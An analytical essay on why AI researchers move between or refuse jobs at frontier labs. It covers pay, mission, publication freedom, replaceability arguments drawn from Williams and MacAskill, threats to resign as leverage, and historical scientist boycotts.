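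*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), an Axios article, cites a source who said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic pays the industry's biggest salaries. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was offering staff software engineers a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000 that summer. So recruits who joined then did not necessarily give up pay for the mission, and many probably got a raise.

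Researchers also like to work on products they admire, and SignalFire suggested that Claude's popularity among programmers helped Anthropic hire them. A prominent recruit can attract former colleagues too. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with John Jumper, soon followed him from DeepMind to Anthropic. Such moves make it hard to infer motives from flows between labs. If one person moves on principle and ten colleagues follow simply to keep working together, one value-based choice can look like eleven. If the first person moved for shares, the group's departure can be mistaken for a moral judgement on the old lab.

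Access to compute doesn't explain well why researchers leave DeepMind, since it can use Google's data centres. But researchers also told Axios that they want influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, which may be easier to get at a younger lab. Some also expect AI systems to automate more of their work, and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. A researcher who thinks this way might put off acting on principle until they are financially secure, or might decide that principle will matter only in the next two years.

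### Freedom to publish

DeepMind limited the publication of some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI to stop competitors from profiting from its research. These limits may have led some researchers to leave. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story in April 2025, reported that papers exposing weaknesses in Google's products had also become harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to do so. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the lab's recruiting got worse over the same period.

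The leavers' destinations weaken this explanation. Three-fifths of them joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and frontier labs in general keep their most valuable methods secret. Shunyu Yao, a physicist who has worked at both Anthropic and DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that core research at the labs no longer led to papers. Someone who trains large models and leaves DeepMind for Anthropic still has to keep their methods secret.

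Moving to another lab for the freedom to publish makes more sense for researchers who study security. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) argued that the science of security flaws should be open by default, because no single organisation could make AI safe alone. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders didn't share this belief, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic staff, he concluded that they treated safety research as publishable but kept model training private. He added that he had received special assurances that others might not get.

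His account separates the decision to leave one lab from the decision to join another, which movement data combine. DeepMind's publication rules explain why he left, but not why he chose Anthropic, because he had also considered a university post and a new nonprofit, and both would have let him publish freely. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a job was easier to leave than a nonprofit if things went badly. His departure looks value-based, since a researcher with no view on openness would have had little reason to fight over it, while his choice of Anthropic reflected both values and practical considerations. He warned readers to "Never trust a company completely" and committed himself for only a year, so his choice was not an endorsement of everything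 Anthropic does.

### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

In June 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with higher pay offers than any before in the industry. This was close to a natural experiment. Pay offers jumped within a few weeks while the rival labs' purposes and policies stayed much the same, so researchers' decisions to accept or decline should show how much money it takes to outweigh everything else.

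Meta's largest packages were worth $300 million over four years, with more than a third due in the first year, according to a *Wired* report cited by The Decoder (2025). At least ten such offers went to OpenAI staff. The first year's stock vested immediately, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* adds that Meta compensated recruits for the equity they forfeited by leaving. Unvested shares, which usually give researchers a financial reason to stay, therefore mattered less. The sums are disputed, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the reports false.

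Within weeks Meta had hired eleven senior engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by CTech's count. Others refused, including a senior researcher whom Meta approached about becoming chief scientist, according to OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people it approached, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate. One OpenAI employee told *Wired* that the reported package was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". It is unclear from the remark how much of that sum reflected moral objections and how much reflected doubts about the job. Other OpenAI staff wondered whether they would have as much influence at Meta.

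Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. In remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted, he explained that Anthropic assigned each recruit a level with fixed pay and didn't negotiate. He thought individual counteroffers would be unfair and would destroy the company's culture. In Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'*, he said that someone shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hit their name with a dart. He also said that far fewer people had left for Meta from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg. In an interview that The Decoder reported, he argued that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which couldn't be bought.

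Amodei had an incentive to say so, and at least one Anthropic engineer, Joel Pobar, went to Meta. Anthropic was also smaller than its rivals, so it had fewer people to lose. The main problem with his claim, though, is that staying at Anthropic turned out to be extremely profitable. Fortune (2025) gave the company's valuation as $61.5 billion that August, and a year later Anthropic was aiming to list at $2 trillion. At those prices, an employee with $5 million of shares in 2025 would have more than $160 million, before dilution from new shares. Nobody could be sure of this at the time, but anyone who expected Anthropic to do well had a selfish reason to turn Zuckerberg down.

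The motives behind the most striking refusals are also hard to identify. In July and August, Meta approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up of about fifty led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The reported offers ranged from $200 million to over $1 billion, and at first everyone declined. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) gives mission as the probable reason. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* describes doubts about Meta's vision and about Alexandr Wang, the young founder running its new division, who had little experience of AI research. A researcher could have those doubts without any moral objection to the job. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, so a founder with, say, 5% of it would already have had $600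 million on paper.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, shows that a researcher's first refusal may not be final. He had previously spent 11 years at Meta. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description that Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise*. He joined Meta in October 2025. Thinking Machines said he left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. In September 2026 he resigned from Meta without giving a reason, CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reports. Someone counting the researchers whom money couldn't move would have included him in August 2025 but not two months later.

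Other choices from that summer didn't last either. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI, and by August 2026 four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left too. Meta's campaign shows that very large sums persuade some elite researchers but not others. It doesn't provide a good estimate of how much the refusers' beliefs were worth to them, because they had so many other reasons to refuse.

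Meta may have had to pay more than a better-liked company would. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook, as Meta was then called. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to military logistics. Views of military work also varied among the 160 AI professionals at American companies whom Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed in 2020, and only about a quarter had a negative view of working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

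Both surveys are out of date because they were done before ChatGPT, when many of the people who now train frontier models were students. They also recorded opinions rather than decisions, so they show which employers might have to pay more, but not how much more.

### Reasons that researchers have given

The most famous moves of 2026 came with little explanation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, writing that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" (The Next Web, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*). Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. That is capability research, so his move to a safety-minded company does not count as a gain for safety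 research.

In June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind today's language models and a joint leader of Google's Gemini, left for OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), he called the decision difficult, praised his colleagues at Google and said he was excited about the new team. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, to bring him and some of his researchers back.

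Jumper announced his own move within two days. His statement, as quoted in The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, thanked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for taking "a real chance" on him early in his career. None of these remarks gives a moral or political reason, but a scientific one is plausible in Jumper's case. DeepMind had spent the previous year reassigning most of AlphaFold's original researchers, many of them to Gemini, and in July the *Financial Times* reported that it had dissolved the dedicated team. By August, 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* notes that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task. A scientist whose project is finished may look for a new one without having quarrelled with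 his employer.

Yao joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that described China as an adversarial nation. He believed that most of his colleagues disagreed with it too. The other 60% mostly involved internal information that he couldn't disclose. He also wrote that Anthropic had been his only job in AI and he didn't want one lab to shape everything he knew.

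A motive that makes up 40% of a decision may or may not be decisive. Suppose Yao's reasons for leaving added up to 100 points, 40 of them from the statements on China. If his reasons for staying came to 70, he would have stayed without the statements, because the other 60 points would not have been enough. If his reasons for staying came to only 50, he would have left anyway. He wrote that, given the statements, he didn't think there was a way for him to stay, which suggests that they were decisive. Some of the undisclosed 60% may also have been a matter of principle.

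If Yao's shares followed the standard start-up vesting schedule, with its one-year cliff, he resigned 12 days before a quarter of them would have vested. Giving up those shares would be better evidence of conviction than any percentage, unless DeepMind compensated him for them.

Yao moved between two American companies, so his move probably wouldn't show up in a count by country. In one such count, a Carnegie Endowment study summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of top AI researchers employed in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. More Chinese researchers are choosing to work at home. National loyalty could be one reason, but better pay and stronger labs in China would have the same effect, and few of those researchers have published an account as candid as Yao's.

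## Whether a refusal changes anything if someone else takes the job

A lab that loses a candidate may just hire the next one. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he declines, the job will go to a rival without his scruples who will probably advance the research faster. He admits that he wants George there partly to keep the rival out.

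Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge an action by the good and harm that result from it, would find it obvious that George should take the job, and he thought they were wrong.

Some AI researchers feel they are in George's position. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who believe their companies are trapped in a race. They think that if they quit, "less conscientious people" will replace them, and that if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton left and announced that he would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

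Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do much the same work if a given person refused it. The argument based on it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a researcher refuses a post, the employer will fill it with someone else.
2. The replacement will do the same work.
3. So the refusal changes nothing.

People excuse taking a harmful job by arguing that someone else would take it anyway, but the same argument would equally discourage them from taking a good one. If a capability researcher makes no difference because others would take the post, then a safety researcher with as many rivals makes no difference either.

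### Will someone else fill the post?

If a researcher turns down a job, the lab will probably fill it. But the person it hires might otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, so it is more useful to ask how many people end up doing this kind of work in total. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours commissioned an economic analysis of the same question in reverse. Its *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers.

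In the standard model of supply and demand, the answer depends on two numbers. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. The size of the elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want to hire falls when pay rises by 1%.

When one worker withdraws, employers are one person short at the old rate of pay, so they bid pay up. Higher pay attracts some new workers and persuades employers to do without some posts, until the two changes together make up for the missing person. New workers arrive in proportion to *s* and posts disappear in proportion to *d*, so

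fall in employment = d / (s + d)

Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, *s* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.75. One withdrawal raises pay by 0.1%. On average, the higher pay attracts 0.25 of a new researcher and leads employers to cut 0.75 of a post. If the two values are swapped, employers cut only 0.25 of a post.

The replaceability argument is right only if that fraction is close to zero. This happens when many people would take the job for hardly any extra pay (*s* is very large), or when employers insist on filling a fixed number of posts at any salary (*d* is zero). The unpopular lab that filled all 100 posts, whatever premium the objectors required, was an example of the second case.

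Nobody has good estimates of *s* and *d* for frontier AI researchers, and knowing that they are scarce isn't enough to tell how much a refusal reduces employment. If only a few hundred people can lead a large pre-training run, *s* is small in the short term. But a lab that spends billions on compute may hire about as many of them whatever their pay, so *d* may be small too. If both are 0.1, one refusal reduces employment by half a worker. Over several years, *s* should grow as high pay draws newcomers into the field and they gain experience, so a refusal probably matters most in the first year or two.

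The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the researcher turns down one lab or the whole industry. A single lab can recruit from its rivals by paying slightly more, so the supply of workers to that lab is much more elastic than the supply to the industry. With a supply elasticity (*s*) of 4 and a demand elasticity (*d*) of 1, one refusal leaves the lab only a fifth of a worker smaller. A researcher who turns down OpenAI and joins Google DeepMind has not reduced the number of people at frontier labs.

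In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job was typically near zero, and used this to partly defend potentially harmful careers. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly because it feared it had put people off valuable jobs. It explained that an employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and that even if half of a job's harm would have happened anyway, the other half could still be a lot.

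Its more recent advice, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), rejects replaceability as an excuse for harmful work at AI labs. It cites the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent, so an extra recruit should increase the amount of work done. High salaries do suggest that good candidates are scarce. But a lab that will pay whatever it takes to fill its posts would also have high salaries, and a refusal there would raise the wage bill more than it reduced the work.

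### Is the replacement as able, as careful or as keen?

A refusal may change the work even when someone else takes the job. 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is some evidence that the chosen candidate would do the job better than the next person in line, though hiring is imperfect. If the work is harmful, a person who is better at it does more harm.

George's rival, by contrast, would get more done than George. The table below combines such differences with the market correction. It assumes that the researcher who refuses would have done 100 units of capability research a year. The first column gives the assumed amount done by the new workers whom higher pay attracts.

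| Yearly work of a full replacement | Work lost if employment falls by 0.75 | Work lost if employment falls by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (less able) | 77.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 (the same) | 75 | 25 |
| 140 (keener) | 65 | −5 |

The refusal backfires only in the bottom right-hand corner, where five more units of work get done than before. When employment falls by 0.25, a refusal backfires only if the replacement does over a third more work than the person who refused. When it falls by 0.75, the replacement has to do more than four times as much. In George's case, any extra zeal from the rival is enough, because Williams stipulated that the rival would certainly get the post and ignored what the rival might otherwise have done. Williams acknowledged that examples like his exclude alternatives that real people have.

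The effect of carefulness is harder to tabulate. Suppose a careful engineer notices a fault that would have ruined a training run, saving her lab tens of millions in computing costs and helping it finish sooner. If she took the job to slow AI development, her care has had the opposite effect. "Better me than someone careless" is a stronger reason to take a job where a researcher can decide which dangers to test for, or can delay a release, than one where managers choose the goal and the researcher only affects how well the team reaches it.

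George would also have to stay reluctant for years while working with people who don't share his doubts. 80,000 Hours warns that people at AI companies may come to take the risks less seriously because of those around them, and that the pay makes it hard to leave. A researcher who takes a job to keep it from someone less cautious could become much like that person.

### One step down the chain

The person who takes a refused job usually leaves another one, which someone else then has to do. Todd (2012) called this the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and criticised analyses that compare a person only with their immediate replacement.

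Suppose Ana declines a capability research job in which she would have done 100 units of work a year. The lab hires Ben, who does 90, so it loses 10 units of capability research. But Ben used to do 60 units of safety research a year at a nonprofit, and his replacement there, Carla, does only 40. Ana's refusal has therefore also reduced safety research by 20 units, and she may consider this overall result worse than if she had taken the job.

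The job she takes next can reverse the result. If she, rather than Carla, takes Ben's old post and does 65 units there, safety research rises by 5 while capability research still falls by 10. So one can't judge a refusal without knowing where the person goes. The chain of replacements ends when someone enters the field from outside or an employer leaves a post empty, and the elasticities *s* and *d* describe how often each happens.

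### MacAskill's argument and its critics

William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote the best-known philosophical defence of taking controversial jobs, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). The paper describes Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If the person who would otherwise get that job would save nine, Sophie saves only one more life a week by taking it. If she instead takes a lucrative job and donates most of her pay, almost all of the donations are extra, because the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given very little.

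MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. She would pay for two charity workers instead of being one, and could choose a charity ten times as cost-effective. Half the good she would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, which doubles the advantage.

He then extended the argument to "morally controversial" jobs, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If Sophie's replacement would have caused the same amount of carbon dioxide emissions, her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. His historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

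This argument relies on the premise that someone else will fill the post, which MacAskill supported by saying that such jobs are very competitive. Competition shows that many people want a post, but not that total employment would stay the same if Sophie, the worker in his example, declined it. If her refusal would reduce employment by a quarter of a worker, she is responsible for about a quarter of the harm when she accepts, and her donations have to make up for it. MacAskill acknowledged that replacement could be considerably more complicated than in his example.

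A critical post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran, Allen, who asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had done, and answered, "More than they have ever made." Allen was judging a whole industry, while MacAskill was considering one more person in it, so both could be right. At AI labs, too, many people refusing together could have an effect that one person's refusal does not.

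80,000 Hours considers "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" a reasonable rule of thumb, though not always decisive. It doesn't recommend capability research to everyone who would donate the proceeds of their shares in a lab, although MacAskill's reasoning might seem to support this now that some employees hold such shares. It recommends avoiding most jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales and fundraising, unless the applicant trusts the company to be a force for good. It is more favourable to work on safety, security and some kinds of policy, which it thinks can reduce risk even at a company that is increasing it overall.

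Some critics find even this too permissive. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues that career advisers should not help a reckless company find staff. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another critic doubts that one extra researcher would substantially improve the odds of aligning smarter-than-human AI, and adds that a lab might forbid its employees from taking important safety discoveries elsewhere.

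80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who was less worried about capability work. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 and might learn enough to do valuable safety work later. The critic's doubt about one extra safety researcher rests on similar reasoning but leads to the opposite advice. If the danger is as great as both believe, even a tiny change in it could matter a lot, for better or worse. Averages can also mislead, because someone who directs a frontier training run has far more influence than a typical conference author.

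In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, despite seeing at least a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity's future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepted that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever their institution is already doing, but he thought a person's own work could outweigh that effect.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He granted that lab staff have more information and resources than outsiders, but he thought that safety work at the labs was not slowing the race enough and that organisations outside them lacked people. If a lab can replace a safety researcher more easily than a small nonprofit can find one, that researcher may make more difference at the nonprofit. Bengio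 founded LawZero, one of the nonprofits that need staff, so he has an interest in the matter, though he could still be right about the shortage.

### What happens when an expert suddenly disappears

Comparing a team before and after a resignation is a poor test of replaceability, because people often leave when a project is already going badly. Sudden deaths give a fairer comparison, since they are usually unrelated to how the work was going.

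Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 star academics who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. For a star with 40 collaborators, that is like losing the work of two or three people on top of the star's own. The effect depended more on shared ideas than on working in the same place or being socially close. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the loss extended to the boundaries of the star's scientific field, which suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could easily replace.

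But losing a scientist doesn't always hurt the field, even when it hurts collaborators. In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published a study of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Collaborators published less in the scientists' subfields afterwards, but people who had never worked with the scientists published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists while they were alive.

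If AI research works the same way, a dominant researcher's departure could change a field's direction more than the amount of work done in it, though the new direction is not necessarily one the researcher would like. In a lab, unlike in an academic field, managers choose the successor and can ask them to continue the same work.

Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied less eminent workers, using German records of about 34,000 unexpected deaths. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. Their wages should not have changed if firms could hire perfect replacements from outside, so the result suggests that firms relied on existing staff because outsiders were not as good. The gains were clearest among colleagues in the same occupation as the person who died. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned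 less, probably because their work had depended on that person.

These results make perfect replaceability unlikely, but they don't show how replaceable a frontier AI researcher is. The German firms were small, while a large lab can move people between teams. Outsiders can also reconstruct much of what a lab knows, as they did with AlphaFold 2. But Google paid billions to get Noam Shazeer and some of his colleagues back, which suggests it didn't think just anyone could do their work. That price may still overstate their effect on the field, because a lab will pay a great deal for someone who puts it ahead of its rivals, even if the rivals might have made the same advance a few months later.

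### Integrity and complicity

Williams thought that George should refuse the job even if all these calculations favour taking it. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the view that people are responsible for the bad outcomes they knowingly fail to prevent, even when someone else brings them about. On this view, if George declines and his rival speeds up the weapons research, George is responsible for the difference. Williams accepted that the rival's work might in some sense be an outcome of the refusal, but he argued that George would not have made the rival do it, because the rival has intentions of his own.

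Williams's deeper point was about integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments and act from them. George can't treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, to drop whenever a rival's enthusiasm changes which choice has the better consequences. If he did, other people's plans would decide what he does with his life.

Williams argued that it doesn't help to count George's distress as a reason against taking the job. If taking it is right, a consistent utilitarian has to regard the distress as irrational and give it little or no weight. But Williams didn't think that integrity always takes priority. In another of his examples, Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. Williams supposed that the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was probably right.

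MacAskill replied that integrity gives no reason to act on a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from a petrochemical job because such jobs normally harm the climate. But if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her pay, integrity requires her to change her mind. MacAskill's example was Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research.

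Whether it matters that someone else would take the job depends on why an AI researcher objects to it. Someone who avoids frontier labs only because they increase the risk of catastrophe should join one if doing so would reduce the risk. But calculating what a replacement would do doesn't answer the objection of someone who thinks it wrong to help build weapons, or to impose a risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it.

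Complicity, which means sharing in a wrong by contributing to it, is a separate worry. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, if ten engineers build a harmful system when ten equally good replacements are available, each engineer can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. If that were a complete excuse, nobody would be responsible for the system.

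Companies can make the same excuse. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under present conditions is that someone else may do it anyway. He warns against bad versions of this reasoning, such as one that adds "and I want to be part of the action". The justification also depends on facts about rivals, which can change.

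Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1944. He thought the work was justified because Germany might build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience before it succeeded. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb the following July.

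As far as anyone can tell, Rotblat's leaving did not delay the bomb. It could not set much of an example either, because he had agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason. But he no longer had to help make a weapon that he thought had lost its justification. He moved into medical physics, and in 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Other physicists could do his job at Los Alamos, but it is much less clear who would have done the work he took up afterwards.

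## Threatening to leave in order to change a lab's policy

A lab that can replace a departing researcher still has to find a successor, wait while the successor learns its methods, and risk a rival learning them from the person who left. Managers may prefer changing a policy to losing the researcher, so a researcher can sometimes achieve more by threatening to leave than by leaving, and keeps the job if the threat works.

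In 2019, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and said, "There aren't enough researchers to go around." Belfield (2020) quoted him at the start of *Activism by the AI Community*, an early survey of campaigns by AI researchers. Belfield concluded that the researchers' successes had depended on a strong shared culture and on bargaining power, which comes from the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree" while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

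### When managers give in

Managers who care only about the lab's finances should give in to a threat if

p × L > D

where

- *p* is the chance, in their judgement, that the staff will really leave if refused;
- *L* is what the lab would lose if they left, through recruiting costs, delays and knowledge passed to rivals;
- *D* is what it would cost to grant the demand, including any further demands that a success would encourage.

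Suppose a lab has a military contract that will earn it $30 million, and a senior researcher threatens to resign unless the lab drops it. Losing her would cost $10 million, mostly in delays, and her managers think there is a 50% chance she means it. The expected loss is $5 million, so they keep the contract. They would keep it even if they were certain she would resign, because $10 million is less than $30 million.

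If nineteen equally valuable colleagues join her, the lab could lose $200 million. The managers may doubt that all twenty would leave, but a 20% chance that they would is enough to change the managers' decision.

| Who threatens to leave | Loss if they go | Chance that they go | Expected loss | Decision on the $30 million contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | keep |
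| Twenty researchers | $200 million | 20% | $40 million | drop |
| Twenty researchers with large unvested grants | $200 million | 10% | $20 million | keep |

The table adds up the losses from individual departures. If twenty people left one team, the total loss would probably be more than twenty times the loss from one departure, because few people would be left to cover the missing work or train replacements.

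Managers can also try to make a walkout less likely by paying retention bonuses. If $15 million in bonuses cut the chance of a walkout from 20% to 5%, the lab would still have an expected loss of $10 million from a walkout. The total, $25 million, is less than the $30 million it would lose by giving up the contract. Bonuses work less well on people who already own $20 million in shares.

A threat is also more credible when staff have somewhere better to go. Someone who objects to military work can plausibly threaten to join a rival that refuses it, but the threat is much weaker if every frontier lab accepts it.

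Belfield thought most conditions favoured AI researchers in 2020. They were hard to replace, and many of their employers sold consumer products that needed constant maintenance and could lose customers after bad publicity. Nondisclosure agreements and the lack of unions reduced their bargaining power. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Belfield also expected universities to train many more AI researchers, which would weaken researchers' position unless demand grew as fast. Meta's offers in 2025 suggest that demand for the most experienced researchers did keep up.

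### Why people let their colleagues take the risk

A group can win policy changes that one researcher can't, but each member has a reason not to take part. Suppose each of the twenty researchers values the lab dropping the contract at $50,000. Signing a joint letter costs each of them $20,000 on average, through annoyed managers and missed promotions. If all twenty sign, there is an 80% chance that the lab gives in, so each gets an expected benefit of $40,000 at a cost of $20,000.

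But if nineteen signatures would succeed 78% of the time, the twentieth raises the chance of success by only two percentage points, which are worth $1,000 to the person signing. She does better by keeping quiet while the others take the risk. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Organisers can reduce the risk to early signers by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. Each new signer also makes the others safer, because a lab can punish one critic more easily than twenty people it needs. Some people sign because they would be ashamed not to, even if their own name adds little. Once nearly everyone has signed, those who haven't stand out and feel pressure to sign.

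People who turn down a lab's job offer can put pressure on it by explaining why, and they lose almost nothing by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. This is weak evidence, because he named no company or practice and the story supports his own strategy. But the mechanism is plausible, since a lab that keeps losing candidates for the same stated reason can see that its policy is hurting recruitment.

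### Earlier refusals by scientists

Scientists jointly refused weapons work long before AI labs existed. In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. A week later eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, publicly urged West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons and said that none of them would help make, test or use any.

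Adenauer met some of the Göttingen Eighteen, as people came to call them, within days. But his party won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army for nuclear weapons within NATO. The warheads were American, so the government didn't need the eighteen scientists' work, and their influence came mainly from their fame. Their refusal would have mattered more if West Germany had tried to build its own bomb, but it had already promised in 1954 not to.

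The second refusal was much larger. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Signers promised not to seek or accept money from the programme. By the following year about 6,500 academic scientists had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

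Even so, the research continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and military contractors, where few people had signed. The pledge may have helped discredit the plan among politicians, but it didn't deprive the programme of the staff it needed.

A small boycott had a quicker result in April 2018. According to Belfield, fifty researchers refused to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The university gave up little by promising this if it had no firm plans to build them.

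### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case at a technology company began in March 2018, when Google's part in Project Maven became public. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Around a dozen people reportedly resigned.

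In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work, so the signers got only part of what they wanted.

Giving up Maven cost Google little money. Executives told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, though leaked emails showed they hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google's parent company took in more than $130 billion in 2018, so Google stood to lose more by alienating its researchers than by giving up even the larger sum.

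In October Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it had doubts about whether the contract fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. It might not have won the contract anyway, so withdrawing may have been a less expensive concession than it looks.

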